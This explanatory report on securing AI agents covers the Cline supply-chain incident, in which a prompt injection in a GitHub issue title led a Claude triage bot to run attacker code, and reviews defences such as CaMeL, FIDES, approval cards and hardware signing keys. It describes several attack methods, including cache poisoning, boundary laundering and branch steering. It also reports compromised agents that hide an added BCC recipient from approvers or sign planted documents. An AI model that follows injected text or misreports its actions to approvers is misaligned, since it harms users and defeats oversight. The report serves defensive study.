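The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). Whenever someone opened an issue, a GitHub workflow started Claude Opus 4.5 and placed the issue's title directly in its prompt. The workflow ran for any GitHub user and let Claude edit files, search the web and run shell commands. Shell access made the bot an agent, although its job of sorting issues needed little more than an assistant.

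Khan wrote a title that presented installing a software package as a routine step before triage. Installing a package can automatically run a script that comes with it, so Claude could start an attacker's code without seeing it. Claude started the code in all of Khan's tests, though he doesn't say how many he ran.

This alone would have given an attacker little. The triage job could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But it shared a cache with the release job, which publishes a test version of Cline every night. As in the TanStack attack, an attacker who controlled the triage job could plant altered components in the cache and wait for the release job to run them.

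The nightly job was meant for test versions, but it could publish to all of Cline's users. It held tokens for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, so a token for Cline's nightly extension could also publish the production one. npm can tie a token to a single package, but Cline released its nightly and production command-line tools as the same package.

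### The unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the problem on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He emailed again on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on X on 18 January, and sent another email on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

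The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded the information, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token and that its audit had found no unauthorised releases.

The reply was wrong about the npm token. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, the company had deleted a different token and left the exposed one active. Staff had seen no active tokens on npm's management page for the organisation, but that page did not list the exposed one. Testing the exposed token would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires such a test. Cline also had a specific warning in the forwarded email that the npm token still worked.

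According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the unauthorised version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 at 19:30, about eight hours after its release, which attached a warning to it.

The unauthorised release had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a report from the security company StepSecurity. That is close to normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) counts 418,545 downloads of the package in the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to install the release, because users and build systems were fetching the newest version anyway.

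The attacker left the main program file as it was in the previous version, changing only the version number and adding a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Wang, Tu and colleagues used in their memory experiments. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and keep a service running in the background. Plate rates the impact as low because the script neither installed nor started that service, and the advisory also rates the severity as low. Plate's assessment better fits what this release did. But the same script could have installed a program that steals passwords, so the low severity reflects the attacker's choice more than any limit on the attacker's access.

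### How the token was taken

Khan reproduced only the first step, using a copy of Cline's repository and his own Anthropic key. He changed the workflow only to get more detailed logs. He worked out the rest of the chain from Cline's workflow files and from how GitHub's cache behaves. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes his later statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

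Rizwan confirms the important parts of that analysis: any GitHub user could trigger the bot, the two jobs shared a cache, and the nightly job had access to the publishing tokens. He also confirms that someone used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0. But he describes the route from the issue title to the token as one an attacker could take, and cites no log of anyone taking it.

The best evidence that somebody did is in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account with a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation account had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published, and closed it five minutes later. The issue's title contained an injection with the same invented package name Khan had used in his test repository.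 Khan confirmed that this repository had been public, so the attacker probably copied the idea from there.

Cline's nightly release job then failed several times between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised the pattern because his open-source tool for demonstrating cache attacks leaves the same trace when it misfires. He concluded that someone had probably poisoned Cline's cache, though he couldn't tell whether they had got in through the triage bot. The anonymous email arrived a week later.

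These events fit together well, but there is no public record of the token leaving the nightly job. The evidence linking the account to the release is weaker still. Bargury's published summary attributes both the theft and the release to the account with high confidence. But his working notes, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), rate the claim that the account published version 2.3.0 as low confidence because there is no direct evidence for it. The low rating seems more accurate, since a second person could have obtained the token. Nobody has publicly identified the account's owner.

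The Hacker News reports the full chain as fact, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Prompt injection is the most likely method, since the weakness was real, somebody tried to exploit it, and signs of a poisoned cache followed within days.

### The missing attestation

StepSecurity's monitoring service flagged the release at 11:40, 14 minutes after it appeared. Likhith lists three warning signs: an ordinary user account, rather than GitHub's automated system, had published the package, the package had no provenance attestation, and it contained a new installation script.

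The unauthorised package had a valid signature. Plate reproduces npm's records for it and for a legitimate nightly build, and both contain a signature made with the same key. The key belongs to npm, which signs the packages it accepts, so the signature shows that the files are the ones npm received, but not that Cline built them. The attacker couldn't produce a provenance attestation with the npm token alone.

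A missing attestation is suspicious only if earlier releases had one. Likhith reports that all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases did. Plate also believes that Cline had set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package directly from a named GitHub workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived token. Cline had apparently also left the older method, which uses long-lived tokens, enabled. But the evidence that earlier releases had attestations is weaker than it looks. The nightly build in Plate's comparison is timestamped 51 minutes after the unauthorised release, and Rizwan writes that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now" include attestations, which suggests they were new.

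Cline has since made trusted publishing the only way to release the npm package. Rizwan reports that no long-lived npm tokens remain and that every new version has an attestation naming its source commit and workflow run.

### If the attacker had published from the release job

With this arrangement, the attack of 17 February would have failed. The attacker took a token from the nightly job and used it after Cline had closed the original hole, by which time a short-lived token would have expired. The attacker would have had to publish while the compromised job was running.

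The attacker's code probably ran in the nightly job. If that job had been publishing with attestations, the code might well have been able to publish a package with a valid attestation from inside it, as the TanStack attacker did three months later. Since nightly and production versions shared one npm package, the attacker could perhaps have released a production version too.

Two of Likhith's three warning signs would then have disappeared. The new installation script would still have stood out, and the scanners that Plate and SafeDep describe both flagged it. But an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could have altered the main program file instead of adding a script. Detecting that change would have required comparing the package with the source code. Cline did this after the incident, file by file, for every npm release from the original exposure period. Doing it before each release would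 require the extra work of an independent rebuild.

Cline also told Khan that its production release workflow required a maintainer's approval. That requirement applied only to the workflow, so the attacker bypassed it by using the stolen token to publish directly to npm.

### Controls and their costs

Several fairly ordinary controls could have stopped the attack, each at a different step. According to Khan, building without a cache adds a few minutes. The downsides given for the other controls are estimates based on what each would change.

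| Link in the chain | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user can start the bot | Start it only for trusted contributors or after a maintainer has looked at the issue | Reports from strangers wait for a person, so the bot saves less work |
| The bot can run shell commands | Let it only read files and label or answer issues | It can't run the code to reproduce a bug |
| The triage and release jobs share a cache | Install all components afresh in release jobs | A few minutes per build |
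| The nightly tokens can publish production versions | Use a separate package and publisher for nightly versions | Nightly users have to switch, and Cline has more accounts to manage |
| Nobody acts on the reports | Monitor the security inbox and set deadlines for replies | Staff time, some of it spent on false alarms |
| The exposed token survives the clean-up | Test the old token after revoking it, or allow only short-lived tokens | A brief test, or releases that depend on GitHub working |
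| Users install the version within hours | Wait two days before installing new versions | Urgent security fixes arrive late as well |

Removing the cache from release jobs looks like the best trade-off. It has little downside, and it protects the tokens even if the model follows every injection. Cline has done this and has also removed the triage bot. Rizwan writes that any future bot will be read-only and have no shell, because giving a model a shell while it reads strangers' text "is functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

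Removing a model's shell access does not always prevent this kind of attack. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes example workflows from Google and GitHub in which a later step inserted the model's output into a script. An attacker could use an issue to influence that output, and therefore the script, without the model running any command. Google changed its workflow after the researchers reported the problem. Such examples matter because developers copy them into their own projects.

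*GitInject* (2026), a study of injection attacks on automated workflows, identifies two settings that determine whether a successful injection can reach a credential: whether the job leaves an access token among its working files, and which commands the agent may run. Cline's case suggests also checking what the job shares with other jobs. The triage job's own GitHub token was weak, but the job could reach publishing tokens through the cache, which a review of that job alone would have missed. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a similar route from an issue-labelling bot towards the npm package of OpenAI's Codex.

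A two-day wait would have protected users from version 2.3.0, which Cline deprecated the same day. StepSecurity, which sells a tool that enforces such a wait, says most attacks of this kind are discovered within a day. But the wait helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime, and a carefully hidden change might go unnoticed for longer.

Users could also refuse any version that lacks an attestation when earlier versions had one. Plate thinks developers can do this by hand for the packages they choose themselves, but not for the hundreds or thousands of dependencies those packages bring in. Package managers such as npm would have to check those automatically.

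## How far can data be kept apart from instructions?

Cline's bot received a stranger's issue title in the same stream of text as its instructions, so its safety depended on the model treating the title as data. Developers can try to make a model better at this by marking outside text, training the model or screening what it reads. They can also design the surrounding program so that the model choosing the actions never reads the outside text.

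### Marking, training and filtering

Marking is the method that takes the least effort. In spotlighting, the software separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers and tells the model what they mean. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the invoice example, the assistant's software could enclose the PDF's text in markers, tell the model not to follow any instructions between them, and then repeat the clerk's request for a summary.

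Developers also try to train the same preference into the model, using many examples of planted instructions to teach it to follow the developer and the user instead. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier, a separate program, usually a smaller language model, that reads the incoming text and blocks anything resembling an injection. In Choi and colleagues' tests, one such classifier missed every forged record.

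*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 such defences, ten for prompt injection and two for jailbreaks. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, which usually used a fixed collection of known attacks.

The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly used automated search. A language model proposed variations on an attack text, and the researchers tried each one on the defended system and started the next round from the most successful. In some tests they also trained the attacking model on the results.

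| Method | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Classifier | PIGuard | 71% |
| Second run | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two marking methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the document, not the user.

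Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful step as something the user's task required, rather than as a command to disobey the user, so repeating the task didn't help. A classifier that blocks such text will also block a lot of ordinary business correspondence.

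The attackers had large computing budgets and could see a classifier's confidence score after each attempt to fool it. The invoice attacker would get no such feedback from the manufacturer's software, but could practise on a copy of any publicly available defence. Newer models have also replaced the ones in these tests. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed against Claude Opus 5.5, but they are a good reason to distrust a low success rate measured with fixed attacks.

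Marking can also fail when the owner asks for something the marked content describes. OpenClaw, the personal agent, wraps outside content in unique markers and adds a security warning. In a small test for *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) gave one unnamed model this warning and a marked note saved from an attacker's email. The note recommended a daily "health check" that reported to a web address. In 19 of 20 trials, when the owner asked for the health check from the email, the model scheduled a job that would report to the attacker's address. The markers correctly showed where the address came from, but using it looked like part of the owner's request.

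### Planning before reading the invoice

In 2023 Simon Willison, who had named prompt injection the year before, proposed splitting an agent into two models. In this dual-model pattern, a privileged model receives only trusted instructions and selects the agent's actions, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted text and has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. Suppose the manufacturer replaces its assistant and payments agent with a single CaMeL system, and the clerk asks it to pay the attached invoice if the amount matches the purchase order.

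The privileged model, or planner, receives the clerk's request and a description of each tool, but not the PDF. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the attachment, extracts the invoice number, amount and account number, fetches the purchase order, compares the two amounts and pays if they match. The system can then follow only the paths in that program.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It stores the text of the PDF in a variable that the planner is never given and passes that text to the quarantined model, which returns the three values. The hidden text in the PDF may well cause this model to return the attacker's account number. If the hidden text were instead an instruction to email the customer list, no email would be sent, because the quarantined model can't send email and the program has no step that does.

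The interpreter also tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on CaMeL, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. The account number's tag names the PDF as its source, and anything the program computes from the number inherits that tag.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. The manufacturer could add a rule that the account number in a payment must come from the supplier register. The attacker's account number came from the PDF, so the interpreter would block the payment.

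Without this rule the attack would succeed, because the program already included a payment and the hidden text only changed the recipient. Fixing the plan stops an attacker from adding actions, while the rules restrict the values used in the planned actions. A fixed plan alone has the same limit as a parameterised query, which will store a false address if someone enters one.

### FIDES and the arithmetic of labels

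Microsoft's FIDES works on similar principles but gives the planner more freedom. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it attaches two labels to all data, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. When the system derives a value *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels:

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, so a result is untrusted if any of the data behind it is. The system keeps this mark, called a taint label, outside the model and applies it to everything derived from untrusted data. For confidentiality, the label can list the people allowed to read the data, and combining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If the clerk and the treasurer may read the invoice, and the treasurer and the auditor may read the bank balance, only the treasurer may read a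 report based on both.

Like CaMeL, FIDES hides untrusted tool results in variables, but its planner may open a variable and read the contents. Everything the planner does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, and the rules block the planner from consequential actions such as payments. The planner can also query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted to a form such as yes or no, which leaves an attacker far less room than free text.

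One rule allows a consequential action only if the planner chose it before reading anything untrusted. The rule can also require certain values in the call to be trusted, but someone has to specify which ones. For a payment, they should include the account number. Another rule allows data to leave only if every recipient has permission to read it.

### What must happen at a handoff

In the original invoice example, the assistant and the payments agent are separate. Suppose each runs its own CaMeL. The assistant's interpreter records that the account number came from the PDF, but the payments agent receives the summary as a request, and its planner treats requests as trusted.

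Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system with this flaw in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator's program inserted the summary into its message to a third agent, which could send emails and Slack messages. That agent's planner read the planted instruction as part of its user's request and added the email to its plan. All three agents ran CaMeL, and the first two never departed from their plans.

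The researchers call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They prove that it can happen in any system where one agent calls another as a tool and some tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that a user can get an agent to include one tool's result in its request to another tool, which is what most people want such systems for.

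Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into a message and a set of variables, which keep their tags. The receiving planner can read the message but not the contents of the variables, and the interpreter blocks the sender from putting anything derived from a tool result into the message. In the invoice example, the message would be "pay this supplier the amount provided", and the account number would travel in a variable still labelled as coming from the PDF.

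Multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, in which each takes requests from only one other. The manufacturer's queue doesn't fit this arrangement, and neither do shared memory and files. Maloyan and Namiot propose rules for such cases. Each item that enters the system gets a source tag with the channel, the sender and the device, and the model can't edit it. When the system derives a new item from items *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, the new item inherits all their tags:

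Π(new item) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(*b*ᵢ) ∪ Π(*b*ᵢ))

Here τ stands for an item's own source tags and Π for the tags it has inherited. A memory note about the invoice would keep the supplier's tag, and so would a payment order based on that note a month later. The model's tool call counts as a new item that inherits the tags of everything in the context window, so the model can't remove a tag by rewording the text.

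A gate outside the model checks the tags before any consequential action. It allows the action if every tag is trusted or if the owner has approved that exact action. Each approval works only once. If the software can't list everything that contributed to an action, the gate refuses it. In the invoice example, the payment order would carry both the clerk's tag and the supplier's, and the clerk's tag wouldn't cancel the supplier's.

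This is a design with a partial prototype, and Maloyan and Namiot have not measured how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. It could block a lot, because tool calls inherit tags from the whole context window, so one outside email could hold up every later action in the session. The tags also identify the supplier's mailbox, not the person using it. If the manufacturer had marked its regular supplier as trusted, the gate would let the altered invoice through. If the clerk read the summary and retyped the account number, the new entry would carry only the clerk's tag.

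A compromised agent might also present the wrong label. Yocam and colleagues tested an agent that attached a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated value to a harmful request. The label's signature was valid, so checking only the signature let the request through. Their full system blocked the request by consulting a record that the agent couldn't edit of what had entered its context. The signature was still necessary when a label passed to another organisation without access to the record.

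In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) describe a system that signs instructions. Each new instruction carries the original request and a link to the previous instruction, and its permissions can only stay the same or shrink. They report that the system detected all their test attacks without a false alarm, but one of the two researchers works for MACAW Security, on whose platform they built it. Like the delegation tokens described earlier, the system wouldn't stop a payment to the attacker unless the original request restricted which accounts could be paid.

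### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues compared three set-ups on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
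| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeLs crossed from one agent to another. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL may be partly because the model is less capable. It completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks, and carrying out an attack also takes a competent agent.

The researchers set no rules on values, so the zeros come from fixing the plan and separating the message from the data. Stopping an attack that changes a value in a planned payment, as in the invoice example, also requires a rule on values. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author of the paper, also helped create CaMeL and works for a company called AI Sequrity. The researchers have released their code, so others can check the results.

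On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The later AssetOpsBench results suggest that how closely CaMeL matches an unprotected agent depends heavily on the model and the tasks.

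Most failures occurred because the planner had fixed its plan before seeing the data. In some, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without accounting for the change. The developers also had to describe the exact format of every tool's output in advance, because the planner writes code to process results it will never see.

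Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in the original AgentDojo when suitable rules were in force. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, its hidden variables and other machinery lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic planner, and some practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES.

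The usual comparison may exaggerate how much these systems reduce task completion. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier label-based designs lost up to 30% of AgentDojo tasks. But those figures count a task as failed if a rule blocks a step, while the unprotected agent gets credit for steps that a real product would refer to a person for approval. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs, assuming that a person would approve any blocked step in a task that ends successfully.

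The PRUDENTIA system builds on FIDES and gives the planner information about the labels and rules so that it can take them into account. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals and reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On WASP, a benchmark whose tasks never depend on the content of untrusted data, it needed no approvals.

PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action based on it. This saves time when the document is a harmless to-do list. But a clerk who vouched for the invoice after looking at the page would also be vouching for its hidden text.

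Other work aims to make the plans easier to check. CaMeL's restricted Python still has features that make it hard to predict how data will move through a program, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes changes for business use. *CaMeLoT* uses temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify a plan before it runs.

These results come from research prototypes. OpenClaw, a product in actual use, labels outside content for the model. But when Maloyan and Namiot examined its code from April 2026, it had no rules outside the model based on where data came from. Its maintainers had declined a proposal to add them. Hermes Agent, a similar product, also had no such defences by default.

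### False values, open-ended tasks and misleading labels

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The rule about the supplier register works because the manufacturer has a second source for the account number. It has no second source for a new supplier, whose account number would have the same label whether it was correct or false. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives an altered recipient address as an example of an attack that CaMeL prevents, but CaMeL does so only if a rule restricts who the recipient may be.

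Other values have the same problem. The manufacturer can take the amount from the purchase order, but it may have no record of its own for a delivery charge or a revised due date. If it accepts those from the invoice, an attacker can change them within any limits the manufacturer sets. Tracking the origin of every value stopped the data forgeries in Choi and colleagues' tests, but it helps only where the system can refuse untrusted values and still finish the task.

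Some tasks can't have a fixed plan. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data contains. Paying an invoice to a known account can meet this definition, but "Do the tasks on my to-do list that are due today" can't, because the actions depend on the list. Fixing a bug also fails the definition if the agent has to read the bug report to determine which files to change.

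For such a task, CaMeL's planner has to write a program that covers every possibility. FIDES can open the document, but its rules then block the consequential actions that the task may require. One compromise is to have the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions. This limits the attacker to that list, though the attacker may still be able to determine which action is chosen.

A fixed program can leave the attacker a similar choice. Suppose the program pays overdue invoices at once and holds the rest for a weekly review. An attacker who gets the quarantined model to report an invoice as overdue avoids the review without adding any action to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and accept that multi-CaMeL allows it.

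Branches can also hide where a value came from. Suppose the program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the invoice says so. If the invoice doesn't, "urgent" stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depends on the invoice. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some such dependencies, and multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw.

A label may be wrong if a tool keeps data between calls. According to Aun and colleagues, CaMeL and FIDES label a tool's reply mainly by the tool's identity and the inputs to the current call. The researchers' signed tool kept data from earlier documents, so a reply could contain a salary while its label reflected only an invoice. They report that CaMeL labelled one such reply as public.

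The supplier register can mislead in the same way if an employee has copied an account number into it from a PDF. A lookup would return the number with a trusted label unless the register also stored where each entry came from.

### Could better training be enough?

The case for relying on training has become stronger since Nasr and colleagues published their results. Attacks on the best models now rarely succeed, as Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 5 show. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Adding CaMeL could not have improved security on that benchmark, but it would have made the agent less useful. A company could reasonably decide that a rare successful injection would do less harm than using CaMeL and losing some tasks every day.

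Training can also protect the open-ended tasks that fixed plans handle badly. For example, a model that recognises a suspicious request in a bug report can still fix the bug. The failure of earlier trained defences doesn't rule out training. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed set, at least against the kinds of attack used in training.

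David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that training makes attacks harder but never rules them out, because the model still does not distinguish between instructions and data. He says designers should therefore expect some attacks to succeed and limit the damage.

The test results don't contradict him. Even if the 949 attacks were a fair sample, the true success rate against GPT-5.5 could be as high as 0.4%. Real attackers also choose their own methods, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of general robustness. They cite a large public contest in which participants found successful attacks on every frontier model they tried.

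Both sides could accept all these figures and still disagree about how much risk is tolerable. A 0.2% success rate may be fine for an assistant whose summaries people check but less acceptable for an agent that makes thousands of payments. An average rate is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who has found a method that works reliably on one company's system.

The manufacturer can protect its payments to existing suppliers without settling the argument, by taking account numbers from its register. This takes little effort, however good the model is. A team that wants an agent to fix bugs reported by strangers has no equivalent source. It has to rely on the model's resistance to injection and on limiting what the agent can do when that resistance fails.

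## What should be approved before an agent acts or signs, and by whom?

An approval gate makes an action wait until a person or a fixed rule allows it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in actual use rely on some form of approval while the agent runs. In the invoice example, the manufacturer could hold every payment order until its treasurer approves it. Whether the treasurer would stop the €18,400 payment depends on what the approval screen shows and how carefully the treasurer reads it.

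### Where a gate can stand

A system can require approval before every tool call, or only before a payment, a signature or a release. The approver can judge different things at each point.

| Gate | What the approver can judge | What the approver may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call | Whether this step is acceptable | What a series of acceptable steps adds up to |
| Before a payment | Whether the company owes the money and the account is right | An account number that was already false when the agent wrote the order |
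| Before a signature | Whether the exact content is what the company decided | A small change in a long document |
| Before a release | Whether the finished package matches its reviewed source | A harmful change that passed the review |

Coding agents often ask for approval before each command, so users face many small decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that actions that are each acceptable can together do something the user has forbidden. A reviewer with a full log can detect this only by reconstructing the sequence. In Hegelich and colleagues' tests, the two agents that leaked a secret through a shared notes file would have passed an approval check that judged each step separately.

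The agent also must not be able to bypass the approval gate, as the attacker with Cline's stolen token did. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the credential for the irreversible action only to a small program at the end of the workflow. Each approval is stored with the evidence the approver reviewed. Before acting, the program checks that record against the finished artefact, the version of the company's policy and the path the workflow took. If that path had no approval gate, the program doesn't act.

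They have not tested this against live attacks. Their checker accepted sound synthetic workflows and rejected those with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or an unguarded path. They also replayed 271,035 recorded decisions and other traces from public sources, but this tested the record-keeping more than the security.

A fixed rule, a person or another model can decide whether to approve an action or signature. A rule such as "pay only accounts in the supplier register" is fast and gives the same answer however persuasive the invoice is, but it covers only what somebody thought of beforehand. A person can notice something nobody anticipated, if the information is on the screen.

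### What the approver has to see

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect an action. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that the software carries out. They take the second condition partly from European payment rules of 2018, which require the code a payer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer has to see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

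Many agent products don't meet these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and its tools. They could measure how tightly approvals were tied to actions in eight of them. In four of those eight, the action could change after it was approved.

The description shown to an approver can be wrong even if the action stays the same, because the agent often writes that description. In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The compromised agent also blind-copies the attacker and leaves that out of the description. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and all 15 approved the email based on that description. When trusted software built the approval card from the email itself, with both recipients listed, all 15 refused.

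With the trusted card, the models caught 98% of all the attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment involved no human approvers.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar card for agents that operate a web browser. Whoever writes a web page chooses the labels on its buttons, so a confirmation that repeats a label may misdescribe what the button does. Their card takes the recipient, the amount and the destination from the form the browser is about to submit. It appears in a part of the window the page can't alter, and shows whether each value came from the user's request or from the page. The browser checks the action again just before submitting it.

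Attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. Agents with the card completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The tests used a program in place of the user, so they show that the card contained the necessary information but not that a busy person would use it.

Approvers also need to know what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. Such prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a short, routine-looking command to run a script authorises everything in the script.

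Even an accurate card could fail to stop the invoice payment. "Pay €18,400 to the account ending 4471" describes the order correctly and matches the summary, and the European rule would tie the treasurer's approval to the attacker's account. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a person may approve a harmful action that the card describes accurately.

The treasurer needs to see that account 4471 isn't in the supplier register and that the number came from an outside PDF. In Maloyan and Namiot's health-check example, the owner could see which tool the agent wanted to use, but not where the web address came from. Taint labels could supply this information and also trigger the gate. The information shouldn't come from the model's own account of its sources, because a forged author name or tool result can mislead the model, as in Choi and colleagues' attacks.

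### Signing keys held in hardware

Approval matters more when an agent can sign things. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, Huawei, August 2026) describes a system for agents that sign code changes, documents and emails.

Developers often store signing keys in ordinary files, which any program the agent can start may be able to read. A password vault is safer, but the key still passes through the computer's memory when software uses it. A hardware keystore, which can be a chip in the computer, a smart card or a separate device, generates the key internally and never releases it. Software sends the keystore the content and gets back a signature, so malware on the computer can't copy the key.

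The attacker can still try to make the agent request a signature. The keystore can't distinguish a request the company wants from one caused by planted text, because both arrive through the same valid session. Sambrook and Sovio call this a confused-deputy problem. They tested it with the key in hardware and their other protections switched off, and planted text got the agent to sign the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials.

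Their full system has five layers:

| Layer | What it does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Accepts only registered agents | Requests from unknown programs |
| 2. Session | Stores the user's exact request before the agent reads anything else, limits the number of signatures and soon expires | Forged or reused sessions |
| 3. Fixed rules | Checks the permitted tools, the signature limit and the payload commitment, and marks content from outside | Substituted content and unapproved tools |
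| 4. Judgement | Has a model compare the action with the user's request, and asks a person in doubtful cases | Some mismatches that the rules don't cover |
| 5. Hardware | Signs without releasing the key | Theft of the key |

The model in the fourth layer receives the user's request and a few technical details of the proposed signature, but not the document or the agent's explanation. Planted text therefore can't influence it directly, although the agent still chooses some of those details. If the model blocks the request, the process stops. Otherwise, a person has to approve the signature if the agent has fetched outside content, the model's verdict is uncertain, or nobody has recorded in advance what the agent should sign.

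A company could undo these protections by using the same key elsewhere, because developers' ordinary tools can access the keystore directly and bypass the first four layers. Sambrook and Sovio therefore recommend separate keys for people and agents, and no direct access to the keystore on machines where an agent can run commands.

### Committing to the invoice payment

The payload commitment in the third layer is a hash of the approved content, recorded before the agent runs. The system later compares it with a hash of the content the agent is about to sign.

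In the invoice example, suppose the manufacturer's purchasing software prepares a payment order, *O*. It takes the €18,400 from the purchase order and the supplier's account number from the register. The treasurer approves *O*, and the software stores its hash where the agent can't change it. The payments agent then reads the summary and submits its own order, *O′*. The payment system signs it only if

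H(*O′*) = H(*O*).

If the agent has entered the account ending 4471, the hashes differ and the system refuses to sign. The comparison took less than a millisecond in Sambrook and Sovio's prototype. It doesn't use a language model, so rewording the hidden text doesn't help the attacker.

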